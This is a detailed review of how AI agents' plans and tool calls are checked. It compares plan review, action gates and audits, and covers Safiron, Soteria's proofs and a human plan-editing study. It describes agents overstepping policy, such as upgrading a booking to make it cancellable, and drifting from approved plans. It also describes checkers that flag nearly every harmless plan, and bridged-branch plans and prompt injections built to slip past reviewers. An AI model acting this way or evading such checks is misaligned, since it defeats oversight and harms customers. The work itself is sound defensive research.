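# Reviewing an AI Agent's Plan Before It Acts Versus Filtering Its Actions and Outputs Afterwards

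## At what points can an agent's work be checked?

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by calling tools in a loop and reading what they return. A tool might be a web search, a database query, a shell command or a payment service, and a tool call is one request to run a tool with specific arguments. Tool calls can change things outside the conversation, so developers put checks around them. Plan review and output filtering are two kinds of checks, and they miss different harms. In plan review, a person or a program reads the agent's full sequence of intended tool calls and approves or rejects it before the first one runs. Output filtering covers later checks on each action the agent proposes, each result its tools return, its final reply, and the record it leaves behind.

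### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from its instructions, the list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call. For a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of calls, until the model returns a final message. Bolin points out that the agent's output is not limited to that message, because the calls can change files on the user's machine. A coding agent's main output is often the code, so a filter applied only to the final message checks the agent's own summary of its work but not the code.

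Agents differ in how far ahead they decide their actions. *How the agent loop works*, from Anthropic's documentation for developers building on Claude, describes a session in which a user asks Claude to fix some failing tests. Claude runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports that they pass. It could hardly have listed the edit in advance, since the right edit depended on which tests failed and what the files contained. When an agent decides each step as it goes, a reviewer can read only the next tool call, never a full plan. Other agents write out the sequence before they call any tools, perhaps with branches ("if the terms allow a refund, issue it; otherwise ask the customer").

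Many systems only partly separate planning from acting. Codex has a tool for updating its plan during a task. Claude's plan mode allows the agent to explore but not to edit source files, so it does some reading before there is a plan to approve. *S³* (Xiao, Wang and Sun, 2026), a paper on defending agents at several stages at once, describes a typical workflow in which the agent plans again on every pass through its loop.

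Huang, Hua and colleagues (2025), who introduced a plan checker called Safiron in *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*, favor checking at the planning stage because by then the agent has produced a complete sequence of intended actions and executed none of them. But in the loop they describe, the agent plans its current sub-task, acts, and returns to planning if it has not met the goal. A reviewer in that system may therefore be approving a plan for only part of the work.

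### One refund, five checkpoints

Suppose a customer asks a travel company to cancel their hotel booking for Friday and refund their card. The company's agent plans four calls: find the booking, read the hotel's cancellation terms, cancel the booking, and refund whatever the terms allow. It will then reply to the customer. The table shows how the refund could be checked at each of five points.

| Check | What the checker can see | What has already happened |
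|---|---|---|
| **Plan review**: the whole plan, before the first call runs | The request and four intended calls, in order, with the refund amount still blank | Nothing |
| **Action gate**: one proposed call, just before it runs | "Refund €180 to the card on booking 7731", and the results of the earlier calls | Two lookups and the cancellation |
| **Result filter**: what a tool returned, before the agent reads it | The payment service's confirmation | The company has sent the €180 |
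| **Reply filter**: the final answer, before the user receives it | "Your booking is cancelled and €180 is on its way" | Everything except the customer reading the message |
| **Trajectory audit**: the full record, after the work is finished | Every call, argument and result, and the reply | Everything, including whatever the customer did next |

A plan reviewer can catch steps in the wrong order, such as issuing the refund before reading the terms, and steps that don't belong, such as exporting the customer list. Reviewing the plan cannot reveal a wrong refund amount, because the agent has not yet determined the amount.

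At the approval gate, the reviewer can see the amount. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, describes a similar case, in which a developer has marked a tool that cancels customers' orders as needing approval. When the model asks to cancel order 123, the software does not run the tool until a person approves. It records an interruption and saves the state of the run, so the person can decide later if necessary. Once the person approves or rejects the call, the same run resumes.

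Rejecting an action can leave a task half finished. If the gate blocks the refund in the booking example, the cancellation has already gone through, and the customer has neither a room nor the money. A Claude agent receives the rejection as though it were the tool's result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. The new approach may be a sensible correction, but it may also be one that the gate does not cover.

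Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists the points at which developers can attach their own checks to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. These include before a tool call, after the call succeeds, when Claude finishes responding and at the end of the session. Of these, only the check before the call can stop it. Once the refund call has run, for example, filtering its result can't recover the money. An older version of the page said that an error raised after the call goes back to Claude as feedback because the "tool already ran".

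But a result filter runs after one call and before the next, so whether it acts in time depends on which call is the dangerous one. Reading the hotel's terms changes nothing in the world. If somebody has planted instructions in those terms to redirect the agent (a prompt injection), the filter on that lookup can remove them before the agent cancels or refunds anything.

In OpenAI's guide, developers use the reply filter to validate or redact the final output before it leaves the system. The filter can withhold a card number, but it can't confirm from the text alone that €180 went to the right card.

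Some questions can be answered in full only from the finished record. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of how agents' work can be traced, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that even a correct final answer does not show whether the tool calls behind it were justified. An auditor reading the booking record might find that the agent cancelled before reading the terms and got lucky. However, the descriptions of logging and provenance systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed mention no signing or other protection against tampering, so readers have to trust whoever holds the log.

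### Two meanings of "post-hoc"

Much of the writing on this subject favors early checks over "post-hoc" ones, but authors disagree about which step a "post-hoc" check follows.

For Cao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The Auton Agentic AI Framework*, a proposal from engineers at Snapchat, it comes after the model has generated an action. A separate module then tests the action against rules and blocks it if it breaks one, all before anything runs. They call this fragile, because the rule-writer has to anticipate every violation that an unconstrained generator might produce. Their alternative restricts the generator. Let C be the set of actions that satisfy every safety rule, and let π_raw(a|s) be the probability that the agent picks action a in situation s. The restricted agent gives zero probability to anything outside C and rescales the rest:

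π_safe(a|s) = π_raw(a|s) / (total π_raw probability of all actions in C), for a in C.

In practice the software masks, token by token, whatever would complete a forbidden action. With a €200 cap on refunds, the agent could never finish writing a call for €500. The mask applies the rules sooner than a gate does, but somebody still has to write the rules that define C. A €180 refund to the wrong person gets past both the mask and a gate unless a rule covers it.

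Huang and colleagues instead classify checks by whether they happen before or after execution, contrasting checks at the planning stage with guardrails that operate "post-execution", after the tool has run. An action gate on the refund is therefore post-hoc by Cao and colleagues' definition but pre-execution by Huang and colleagues'. Two engineers can agree on every fact about that gate and still disagree about whether post-hoc filtering is dangerous, because they define "post-hoc" differently.

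Other papers use these terms differently. Wang and colleagues reserve "post-hoc" for audit and diagnosis, as does Koch (2026) in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, which presents a method for turning governance standards into working controls. Xiao and colleagues use "pre-execution" for safety training and filters on the user's input, so plan review falls in their execution stage. Huang and colleagues call the plan a "trajectory", which elsewhere usually means the record of what the agent did.

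What counts as "before execution" affects the argument for plan review. Huang and colleagues write that existing guardrails mostly operate after execution, but one system they cite, AgentSpec, enforces rules on generated plans and tool invocations, according to Xiao and colleagues. On any ordinary reading, that is before execution. More importantly, one of Huang and colleagues' main reasons for early intervention is that some harms cannot be undone once the agent has acted. This is a good reason to prefer any check before a call to any check after it, so it supports an action gate as much as plan review. Koch cites them on this point and then puts runtime guardrails where the harness dispatches tool calls, which makes them action gates. Huang and colleagues also give a reason to prefer plan review to a gate, which is that a plan shows the full sequence of actions, while a check on a single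 action has only a local snapshot.

### How to score a check

Four measures recur in the experiments. Attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve their harmful goal. False alarm rate is the share of harmless plans, actions or tasks that the check wrongly stops. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes with the check in place, and delay is the time the check adds.

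In a hypothetical test, the booking agent faces 20 attacks and 100 harmless requests. Without a check, 12 attacks succeed and the agent completes 90 of the harmless requests. With a gate, 3 attacks succeed, and the gate wrongly stops 8 harmless requests. The agent would have failed two of those eight anyway, so it completes 84. The gate therefore reduces attack success from 60% to 15%, with a false alarm rate of 8% and a drop in utility from 90% to 84%. If the gate takes two seconds per call, it adds eight seconds to a task with four calls, while a three-second plan review adds only three seconds because it runs once.

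A gate that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0%, but it also has a false alarm rate of 100% and a utility of zero.

Real checkers come close to this. Huang and colleagues gave general-purpose models 1,672 plans to judge, 671 of them risky. GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model, flagged 99.7% of the risky plans, which looks superb until one reads its overall accuracy of 40.4%. Those two figures imply that it got about 669 risky plans right and only six or seven of the 1,001 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of roughly 99%. Flagging every plan unread would have scored 40.1%. (The paper labels the 99.7% figure "precision". By its own definition it is the share of risky plans caught, which statisticians call recall, and that label can mislead a reader who skips the appendix.)

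A check can also reduce utility when it is right. Xiao and colleagues built tasks that mix a harmless errand with a hazardous one, such as putting a book on a table and then pouring water onto a television. A version of their system that only blocked what it detected had an attack success rate of 0% for five of the six kinds of risk. But it completed none of the harmless errands in three of those five, and only about 15% and 9% of them in the other two. In the sixth kind, the agent's plan is benign but the action it executes is not. The system detected the hazard in every case but never prevented it, which is why detection needs a separate column from prevention.

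Attack success rates also need to be compared with the rate when there is no guard. Without one, attacks in two of that test's six risk categories succeeded only 55% to 58% of the time, so a check should not be credited with stopping the 42% to 45% that fail anyway.

A false alarm rate needs a unit, such as per call or per task. If a gate wrongly stops 1% of harmless calls and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 26% of harmless 30-call tasks at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰). A plan reviewer that judges each task once, with the same 1% rate, will interrupt 1% of them.

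Delay accumulates in a similar way. Cao and colleagues describe total time in a loop that runs one step at a time as the sum of model time and network time over all steps. A check on every call lengthens every step. Developers can reduce the delay by running a check in parallel with the agent. OpenAI recommends this for checks on the user's input when speed matters most. It recommends a blocking check, which finishes before the agent starts, when the cost or risk of letting the agent start is too high.

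### Is earlier safer, or is later better informed?

If a reviewer rejects a plan before the agent acts, only the time spent writing it is wasted. Later checks can examine actual arguments and results, some of which a plan may leave unspecified. Xiao and colleagues assert that information available early is a poor guide to risks that emerge late, but also that late detection may come after the damage.

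The two claims are compatible, and we can't rank the checks by arguing from principle. We need evidence about how much of a harm is already visible in the plan when someone approves it, and how much of the rest a later check can still stop or reverse.

By Koch's criteria, a check belongs before the action when the harm is hard to undo, the software can observe the relevant facts in time, and the rule is clear-cut. In Koch's example of a purchasing agent, requiring human approval for orders above €5,000 easily meets these criteria, since the amount is known just before the order goes out. A requirement that the agent rank suppliers fairly does not meet them, so Koch would enforce it through the design of the ranking, periodic audits, and human review of exceptions.

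## How do people and models review a plan before it runs?

A reviewer can approve a whole plan only if the agent writes one before it acts and then follows it. Engineers call this design plan-then-execute. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025), a guide for developers, describes four roles in it. A planner, usually a strong language model, turns the user's request into structured steps, such as a machine-readable list with a task description and a required tool for each step. A verifier checks the steps for faulty logic, security problems and departures from the user's goal. A refiner, or in some systems the planner itself, fixes whatever the verifier flagged. An executor then carries out the steps one at a time.

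The verifier can be a person, a second language model or a program that applies fixed rules. If it is a language model, Del Rosario and colleagues advise giving it a different prompt, persona or underlying model from the planner's, so it is less likely to repeat the planner's mistakes. Changing only the prompt is probably the weakest of these precautions, since the model still has the same gaps in its knowledge.

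What the reviewer approves depends on the executor. Some executors are ordinary code that maps each step to one tool call. Others are agents that receive a step such as "cancel the booking" and choose the calls themselves, so the reviewer approves a list of goals before the calls are decided.

Settling the plan early also gives some protection against prompt injection. If the travel company's agent settles on its four calls before it opens the hotel's cancellation terms, instructions hidden in those terms can't add a fifth call, but they can still corrupt the data passed between approved steps. Del Rosario and colleagues give the example of a plan to find a company report on the web and email a summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the website can get malicious text into that email without changing any of the plan's steps.

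### Two systems that show people the plan

*Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes a framework for running agents where mistakes are expensive. One deployment is in the control room of the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in Berkeley that supplies X-ray and ultraviolet light to more than 40 experimental stations. Osprey generates a complete plan before it calls any tool, and shows which steps depend on the results of others. If plan approval is switched on, the software then pauses so the operator can approve, edit or reject individual steps.

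In Hellert and colleagues' worked example, an operator asks the agent to look up the smallest and largest gaps of the accelerator's insertion devices (magnet assemblies with an adjustable gap) over the past three days, write a script that moves each device across that range and back, and measure the beam at 30 points along the way. They estimate that an expert takes a couple of hours to prepare such a job. The plan lists the stages: find the right control variables among more than 10,000 channels, fetch the history, work out the range, run the measurement and plot the results.

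An operator reading this plan can see that it will move hardware, and in what order. The plan doesn't include the range of movement, which depends on data the agent hasn't fetched, or the script, which a language model writes partway through the run. Osprey therefore has a second check. At the Advanced Light Source, a person must explicitly approve every step that controls the machine, whether or not the operator reviewed the plan. This is an action gate, "post-hoc" only in that it comes after the model has proposed the action.

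*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OPENDEV, an open-source coding agent. When the user asks for a plan, or uses a word that suggests one, such as "design" or "architect", the main agent starts a separate planner. The planner can read files and search the code but has no tools for editing it. It saves a plan with seven parts: the goal, the context, files to modify, files to create, implementation steps, ways to verify the result, and risks. The user approves the plan or sends it back with comments for another attempt.

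Bui's first design put the main agent itself into a restricted planning mode. The agent sometimes failed to leave that mode, and a person had to step in. Bui then left the editing tools off the planner's list, which made the mode unnecessary.

Once the user approves, the main agent works through the steps with its full set of tools. Approval therefore doesn't confine it to the plan, and if it departs from the plan, OPENDEV's separate rules for individual tool calls have to catch it. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend a stricter design that gives the executor only the tool the current step needs, so an executor adding up a bill cannot send an email. OPENDEV's agent can also call the planner again when something unexpected turns up, such as a failing test that points to a deeper problem. The revised plan then needs its own review, because the user approved only the original.

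Both systems also lose some of the protection against injected instructions because their planners read from other sources before they plan. OPENDEV's planner explores the codebase, and Osprey can draw on databases and other outside sources while it works out what the task is. A malicious comment in a source file could shape the plan, and the person reviewing the plan would have to notice the comment's influence.

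### Do people catch bad plans?

Hellert and colleagues do not report how often operators spot a faulty plan. The best evidence on this comes from an experiment with 248 people recruited online, described in *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025). The participants worked with an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old and weak model by current standards, on six simulated tasks such as exchanging currency, booking flights and setting alarms. The researchers chose three tasks for which the assistant's plan was correct and three for which it was flawed. Half of the participants could edit the plan. Separately, half could correct the assistant's actions during execution.

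Editing helped with the plan for the currency task, in which the assistant had put the user's two transactions into a single step. The executor turns each step into one action, so it would have skipped the second transaction. When execution was automatic, the success rate on this task was 0% with the original plan and 10% when participants could edit it. The tutorial had explained the one-action rule, but most participants still missed the problem.

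People also made correct plans worse. All three correct plans started with the top grade of 5, and their average grades fell to between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing. For the alarm task, success under automatic execution dropped from 95% to 75%. Participants deleted steps 394 times and added them 183 times, and some deletions presumably removed details that the executor needed.

Across all six tasks, involvement in planning made no significant difference to the share of correct results. When plans ran automatically, 54% of results were correct without editing and 47% with it. When people could also correct actions, the figures were 53% and 56%. Involvement did not raise people's trust in the assistant or make them better at telling which plans deserved trust. It made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating, and lowered people's confidence in the plans. One participant wrote, "I mostly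 left the default plans (they looked fine)."

People can find a bad plan convincing. The plan for the currency task never produced a correct outcome, yet among participants who could only read it, 89% of one group and 80% of the other said they trusted it to do so. The other two flawed plans won similar levels of trust. He and colleagues counted any trust in an imperfect plan as misplaced, which is a little harsh, because the flawed credit-card plan gave the right result in 78% of fully automatic runs.

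The experiment doesn't support the assumption that showing people the plan is enough, but it also doesn't prove that people can't review plans. The participants were not experts, the stakes were imaginary, and the flaws were clerical ones, such as crammed steps and missing details, rather than a planted theft or data leak. Participants also had to repair the plan by hand, whereas an OPENDEV user can send it back with a comment. An accelerator operator reading a plan for a familiar machine might do far better.

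It also shows that an agent can often fail even with a good plan. Of the 717 cases He and colleagues examined in which the plan had the top grade, 235, about a third, still ended in a wrong result. In nearly half of these failures the agent filled in a wrong argument, and in almost as many it failed to produce a valid action at all, and a reviewer could not find either error by reading the plan.

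### Safiron, a model trained to review plans

Safiron, the plan checker that Huang and colleagues built, takes over the verifier's role. Agents write their plans in many formats, so a separate model called the adapter first converts each plan into a standard form, a list of actions plus a response. Huang and colleagues trained the adapter on 3,152 examples in ten formats, including XML, bullet points, numbered steps and timestamped logs. When they left two formats out of training, the adapter still converted plans in those formats well.

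Safiron is a small model with about 8 billion parameters. It outputs a verdict of harmless or risky, a risk type, and a short explanation. If the booking agent planned to refund a stranger's card, the right answer would be "risky", "property and financial loss", and an explanation that the card isn't the customer's. The other seven risk types are privacy violations, misinformation or unsafe content, disrupted services, unauthorized actions, external attacks such as prompt injection, bias, and a lack of accountability.

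Training such a model takes thousands of harmful plans, but real ones are rare and seldom public, so Huang and colleagues built AuraGen to generate them. A language model receives a description of an environment and its tools, invents a user request, and writes a harmless plan for it. A model then alters the plan to introduce a chosen type of risk, using one of four methods. The table illustrates each method with the booking plan (find the booking, read the terms, cancel, refund). These examples are not from the training data.

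| Method | What changes | The booking plan afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Single step** | One action becomes harmful | Find the booking, read the terms, cancel, refund a stranger's card |
| **Multiple steps** | A harmful sequence replaces several consecutive actions | Find the booking, read the terms, add a new payee, send them €180 |
| **New branch** | The agent abandons the task and the plan ends in harm | Find the booking, export the customer list, post it online |
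| **Bridged branch** | The plan makes a harmful detour but keeps its original last action | Find the booking, export the customer list, post it online, refund |

The bridged branch is designed to get past a reviewer who checks only the plan's outcome. It is also the strongest argument for reviewing the whole sequence of steps, because the customer gets the refund and has no reason to complain.

Corrupting one step of a plan can make the later steps absurd, and a model trained on such plans could learn to spot absurdity instead of risk. AuraGen therefore uses another model to score every corrupted plan on five criteria, such as whether the later steps still make sense and whether the risk label fits. Low-scoring plans may be removed. The training set contains about 20,000 plans, with a median of nine actions per plan. Each method produced roughly a quarter of the risky plans.

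Training then had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the correct answers for example plans. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it wrote its own answers and received a reward R for each:

- R = 1 for correctly calling a plan harmless, or for calling it risky and naming the right type
- R = 0.5 for correctly calling a plan risky but naming the wrong type
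- R = 0 for a wrong verdict

The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several answers about the same plan. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers receive rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the answers score +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely. Huang and colleagues mixed plans the model already judged correctly with plans it misjudged, because training on the hard ones alone was unstable.

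The reward scores a missed danger and a false alarm as equally bad, but the training data contained four risky plans for every harmless one. Huang and colleagues chose this ratio after finding that the mix mattered much more than the amount of data. Raising the number of examples from 2,000 to 10,000 made little difference.

### The benchmark and the scores

Pre-Exec Bench is the set of 1,001 harmless and 671 risky plans on which GPT-5-mini raised so many false alarms. To build it, Huang and colleagues took scenarios and tools from an existing safety benchmark and had eight open-weight models write the plans. For each scenario, one model wrote a harmless plan, and the same model or a different one injected a risk by one of the four methods. Three reviewers, two doctoral students and an undergraduate in computer science, then judged each pair of plans independently and kept it only if all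 three found it plausible, coherent and correctly labelled. In a second pass, they removed near-duplicates and balanced the four methods.

GPT-5 caught 99.0% of the risky plans, but its overall accuracy was 42.5%. By the same calculation as for GPT-5-mini, it judged only about 47 of the 1,001 harmless plans correctly, which is a false alarm rate of about 95%. The last column of the table gives the false alarm rate for other models.

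| Model | Risky plans caught | Overall accuracy | Implied false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.0% | 42.5% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8% | 43.8% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 82.2% | 60.6% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.3% | 62.3% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.2% | 65.2% | 31% |
| Safiron, first training stage only | 93.9% | 95.6% | 3% |
| Safiron, both stages | 97.3% | 94.9% | 7% |

These scores are from 2025, and every general-purpose model in the table has since had successors. Only Safiron did well at both catching risky plans and avoiding false alarms. The other models either flagged nearly every plan or missed a fifth to two-fifths of the risky ones. Safiron's second training stage increased the share of risky plans it caught but roughly doubled its false alarms.

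Safiron was weaker at classifying risks than at detecting them. It identified the right type for 64.6% of the risky plans it caught, compared with 35.5% for GPT-5. A person deciding what to do about a flagged plan would get the wrong label about a third of the time.

With a 7% false alarm rate, most of Safiron's flags would also be false if risky plans were rare. Two-fifths of the benchmark's plans are risky, but the share for a working agent is hopefully far lower. If 10 plans in 1,000 were risky, Safiron would flag all or nearly all of those 10, along with about 66 of the 990 harmless ones, so only about one flag in eight would point to a risky plan.

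### Does the result hold up outside the benchmark?

Part of the gap between Safiron and the general-purpose models may come from the scoring. Huang and colleagues identified harmless verdicts by searching for one fixed sentence, "There are no risks in these actions," which Safiron had learned to produce in training. A general-purpose model that called a plan safe in its own words, or added a minor caveat, could have been counted as raising an alarm. The prompt printed for Safiron also includes a request to explain "any security or safety risks", and a cautious model can find some risk in almost any plan that involves money or personal data. These factors probably don't explain all of GPT-5's 95% false alarm rate, but the figure partly measures how the model responds to a particular prompt and scoring rule.

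Safiron also had an advantage because its training plans resembled the test plans. Language models produced both sets, injecting risks by the same four methods, and Mixtral-8×22B, which generated the training data, was one of the eight models that wrote the benchmark. Safiron may have learned, at least in part, to recognize injected steps.

Training and testing weren't completely separate either. Huang and colleagues state that they kept the benchmark strictly out of training, but the best filter they tried on AuraGen's output was a small classifier trained on reviewers' decisions to keep or discard the benchmark's raw material. The leak is minor, since those decisions were about a plan's quality, not its risk. In their comparison, the filter raised overall accuracy only from 93.9% to 95.1%, though it helped more with naming the risk type.

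In a fairer test, two human experts injected the risks by editing harmless AuraGen plans for two multi-agent systems, which gave 50 harmful and 50 harmless plans for each. With the adapter, Safiron judged over 90% of the plans correctly, somewhat below its benchmark score. This suggests that it detects more than patterns typical of language models. But with only 100 plans per system, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, and the harmless plans still came from AuraGen.

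None of these plans contain tool results, so the scores don't cover harm that depends on what a tool returns, such as the wrong refund amount. Oddly, the prompt has a field for the agent's response. An agent that hasn't acted yet has no outcome to report, and a reviewer given such a response would have more information than a true plan contains.

Safiron did much worse on material that its makers hadn't designed. *StepGuard* (2026), which introduces a rival guard model, compares Safiron with GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from 2026. On three benchmarks that use records of agents' work instead of plans, Safiron's accuracy averaged 56.4% and GPT-5.4's averaged 83.0%. On single proposed actions, Safiron scored 65.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 81.3%. Safiron wasn't trained for either task, so these results don't refute its scores on plans, but they make it doubtful that Safiron learned to recognize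 harm in general. A developer whose agent writes plans unlike AuraGen's should test Safiron on those plans before relying on the 94.9%.

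## Can a plan be proved to follow the rules before it runs?

Some of Safiron's verdicts are wrong, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. When a rule is exact enough to write as a logical formula, a program can instead prove that no route through the plan breaks it, or find a route that does. Such a proof doesn't guarantee that the agent will comply with the policy, because the formula may not match what the policy's writers meant and the agent may not follow the plan.

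*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, Soteria, that uses an automated verifier to prove that an agent's plan follows the rules before any tool runs, then checks each tool call again when the agent proposes it.

### Turning a policy into formulas

Setup happens once for each area of work. A language model reads the company's written policy and the descriptions of its tools, then drafts two kinds of rules. One kind, the tool contract, covers a single tool call. It states a precondition that the inputs must meet and a postcondition that the output is guaranteed to meet. A payment tool's contract might require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number.

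A policy specification covers the sequence of calls. Suppose an airline forbids cancelling a booking if the passenger has already flown part of it. In slightly simplified notation, the rule becomes:

∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: NoFlown. (c′ ≺ c) ∧ (c′.booking = c.booking) ∧ (c′.result = true)

One formula requires every call that cancels a booking to come after a flown-flight check on the same booking that returned "true", meaning nothing had been flown. Other formulas can track where a value came from. For example, one requires a refund amount to derive from a lookup of the same reservation, so the agent can't make it up.

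People then compare the draft with the policy clause by clause and add whatever is missing. He, Desai and colleagues spent a few hours on each of three benchmarks and ended up with 98 formulas.

This human check matters because models make many mistakes in drafting rules. *NOMOS* (2026), which presents a compiler from written policies to action gates, reports structural defects in 29 of 79 machine-drafted airline rules and 7 of 53 retail rules. Its checker compares the names in a rule with those in the tools' published descriptions, but doesn't compare the rule with the policy, so it can't detect a well-formed rule with the wrong meaning. Wrong meanings may be the bigger problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark in which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from plain English into a formal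 planning language had the right meaning.

### A cancellation that skips a check

In Soteria's worked example, a customer asks to cancel reservation RES123. Two rules apply: the passenger must not have flown any of the flights, and the customer must have made the booking within the past 24 hours. The planner, a language model, writes its plan as a set of states with transitions between them. Each transition makes at most one tool call, and some have a guard, a condition that must hold before the agent can take that transition.

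| State | Tool call | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| **Look up** | Fetch booking RES123 | Check age |
| **Check age** | Compute the hours since booking | Apply rules |
| **Apply rules** | None | If 24 hours or less, Cancel; otherwise, Not permitted |
| **Cancel** | Cancel RES123 | Done |
| **Done** / **Not permitted** | None | The plan ends |

The plan reads sensibly, and a busy person might well approve it. But it never checks whether the passenger has flown.

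Soteria translates the plan and the rules into Dafny, a language with an automated verifier. For each state s, the verifier uses a formula Σ(s) to describe everything that could be true when the agent reaches s. Each tool call adds its tool's postcondition to this formula, and each guard adds its own condition. The verifier must then prove three things.

The proof starts with the tool contracts. For a call with precondition P behind a guard g, it must show that Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P, meaning that what is true at that point guarantees valid inputs. It must also show that the plan can't get stuck, which requires every state to be reachable and the guards leaving each state to cover every case. The guards here do, because a booking is either at most 24 hours old or older.

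The plan fails the third proof, which is about policy. The verifier keeps an imaginary log of calls to each tool the rules mention, with a step number for each call. At every end state, it tests the formulas against these logs. On the route to "Done", the log of cancellations has one entry, and the log of flown-flight checks is empty because no state makes that call. The formula requires an earlier, matching check for each cancellation, so this route fails. The route to "Not permitted" passes because it contains no cancellation.

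Dafny reports the failure, and Soteria rejects the plan before the software has made any calls to the airline's systems. Soteria also sends the planner the rule that the plan broke. The planner then writes another version, and the verifier checks it.

Just adding the missing call wouldn't be enough, because the formula requires the answer "true" and the verifier has to allow for "false" unless the plan branches on the answer. A correct plan looks up the booking, confirms that the passenger hasn't flown, computes the booking's age, and cancels only if both conditions hold.

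The proof guarantees that an agent following the plan will find out whether the passenger has flown before it cancels. This partly solves the problem with the hotel refund, where the plan reviewer couldn't see the amount because the agent hadn't determined it yet. A proof can't supply the amount, but it can guarantee that an agent following the plan will take it from the hotel's terms.

Longer requests produce bigger plans with more places for errors, so Soteria keeps a library of sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancelling and refunding. It verifies each sub-plan separately, and the planner can then use that sub-plan like a tool with its own contract. With GPT-5.4-mini, a small 2026 model, 65 of 68 airline plans passed verification within eight retries when the library was used, compared with 38 of 60 without it. If a plan still fails after the last retry, Soteria uses the best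 partly verified version and adds the unproved rules to the agent's prompt as warnings.

All of this assumes that the tools behave as their contracts describe. The verifier also rejects plans that loop back to an earlier state, and it may run out of time on a hard proof.

### Checking the agent against the plan

In the mode that He, Desai and colleagues tested, the agent sees the remaining steps as a flowchart but can still make other calls. Soteria therefore adds a monitor. This monitor is an action gate, so it is "post-hoc" only in that it comes after the model's proposal.

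The monitor appends the proposed call to the record of the run and tests the formulas on the actual values, which takes far less work than a proof. If the agent tries to cancel RES123 too early, the monitor blocks the call and returns a message that the flown-flight check must come first. The agent can then use the flowchart to return to a permitted sequence of steps. After each call, the monitor also compares the result with the tool's postcondition. If they don't match, the run ends, because the proof assumed that the postcondition would hold.

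In a stricter mode, the agent can make only the calls that the verified plan allows at that point. This keeps the agent's actions within the plan, but it would also stop the agent from looking up a second booking if the customer unexpectedly asked about one.

### Results on 207 tasks

He, Desai and colleagues compared Soteria with an unguarded agent and three run-time checks. Of these checks, NeMo Guardrails uses a language model to judge each call, while AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts apply written rules. The tests covered 50 airline and 114 retail conversations with a simulated customer, plus 43 tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark involving files, documents and terminals. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking any rule.

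Soteria had no rule violations with any of the four models. The other methods avoided violations in at most 93% of tasks. The table gives the highest success rate among the alternatives, which include using no guard, followed by Soteria's.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50% → 60% | 20% → 35% | 2% → 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36% → 62% | 39% → 46% | 2% → 16% |
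| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% → 70% | 32% → 56% | 5% → 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% → 88% | 47% → 90% | 12% → 19% |

Soteria was expensive in conversations because it writes a new plan each time the customer replies. An airline task cost $0.80 with Opus, compared with $0.32 for the unguarded agent, and $0.125 with GPT-5.4-mini, compared with $0.03. Planning took a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per turn, depending on the model, and with every model 99% of turns took no more than about 8 seconds. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan each, and on these Soteria cost less than the unguarded agent with all four models ($0.43 compared with $0.97 for Opus).

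To find out which parts of the system mattered, He, Desai and colleagues added them one at a time on the airline tasks. Each cell gives the figure for GPT-5.4-mini first, then the figure for Gemini 3 Flash.

| Configuration | Tasks completed | Completed with no violation | Total violations | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 54% / 58% | 44% / 32% | 13 / 27 | $0.10 / $0.11 |
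| + verification | 56% / 56% | 46% / 32% | 10 / 24 | $0.15 / $0.15 |
| + sub-plans | 54% / 62% | 50% / 38% | 12 / 22 | $0.15 / $0.12 |
| + run-time monitor | 60% / 62% | 60% / 62% | 0 / 0 | $0.13 / $0.13 |

Verification removed three violations with each model, and the monitor removed the rest. Nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's plans passed verification once it had sub-plans, so most of the 12 violations left after verification probably came from the agent departing from a sound plan, which verifying the plan does little to prevent.

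### How much credit does the proof deserve?

The monitor blocks calls using the same formulas that define a violation, so for most of the rules, zero violations shows only that the monitor worked. It doesn't show whether the formulas capture the policy, and He, Desai and colleagues report correcting some formulas and adding others while auditing the results.

Some gaps seem to remain. The airline's policy sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The printed formula allows either amount, and a separate formula requires only that the flight was cancelled or delayed. An agent could therefore pay $100 per passenger for a delay and still be recorded as breaking no rules.

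In another case, an unguarded agent upgraded a booking to business class to make it eligible for cancellation. The researchers call this a workaround that the policy does not permit. But the cancellation formula accepts any booking that an earlier lookup showed as business class, so an agent could apparently upgrade the booking, look it up again, run the flown-flight check and then cancel it without a violation.

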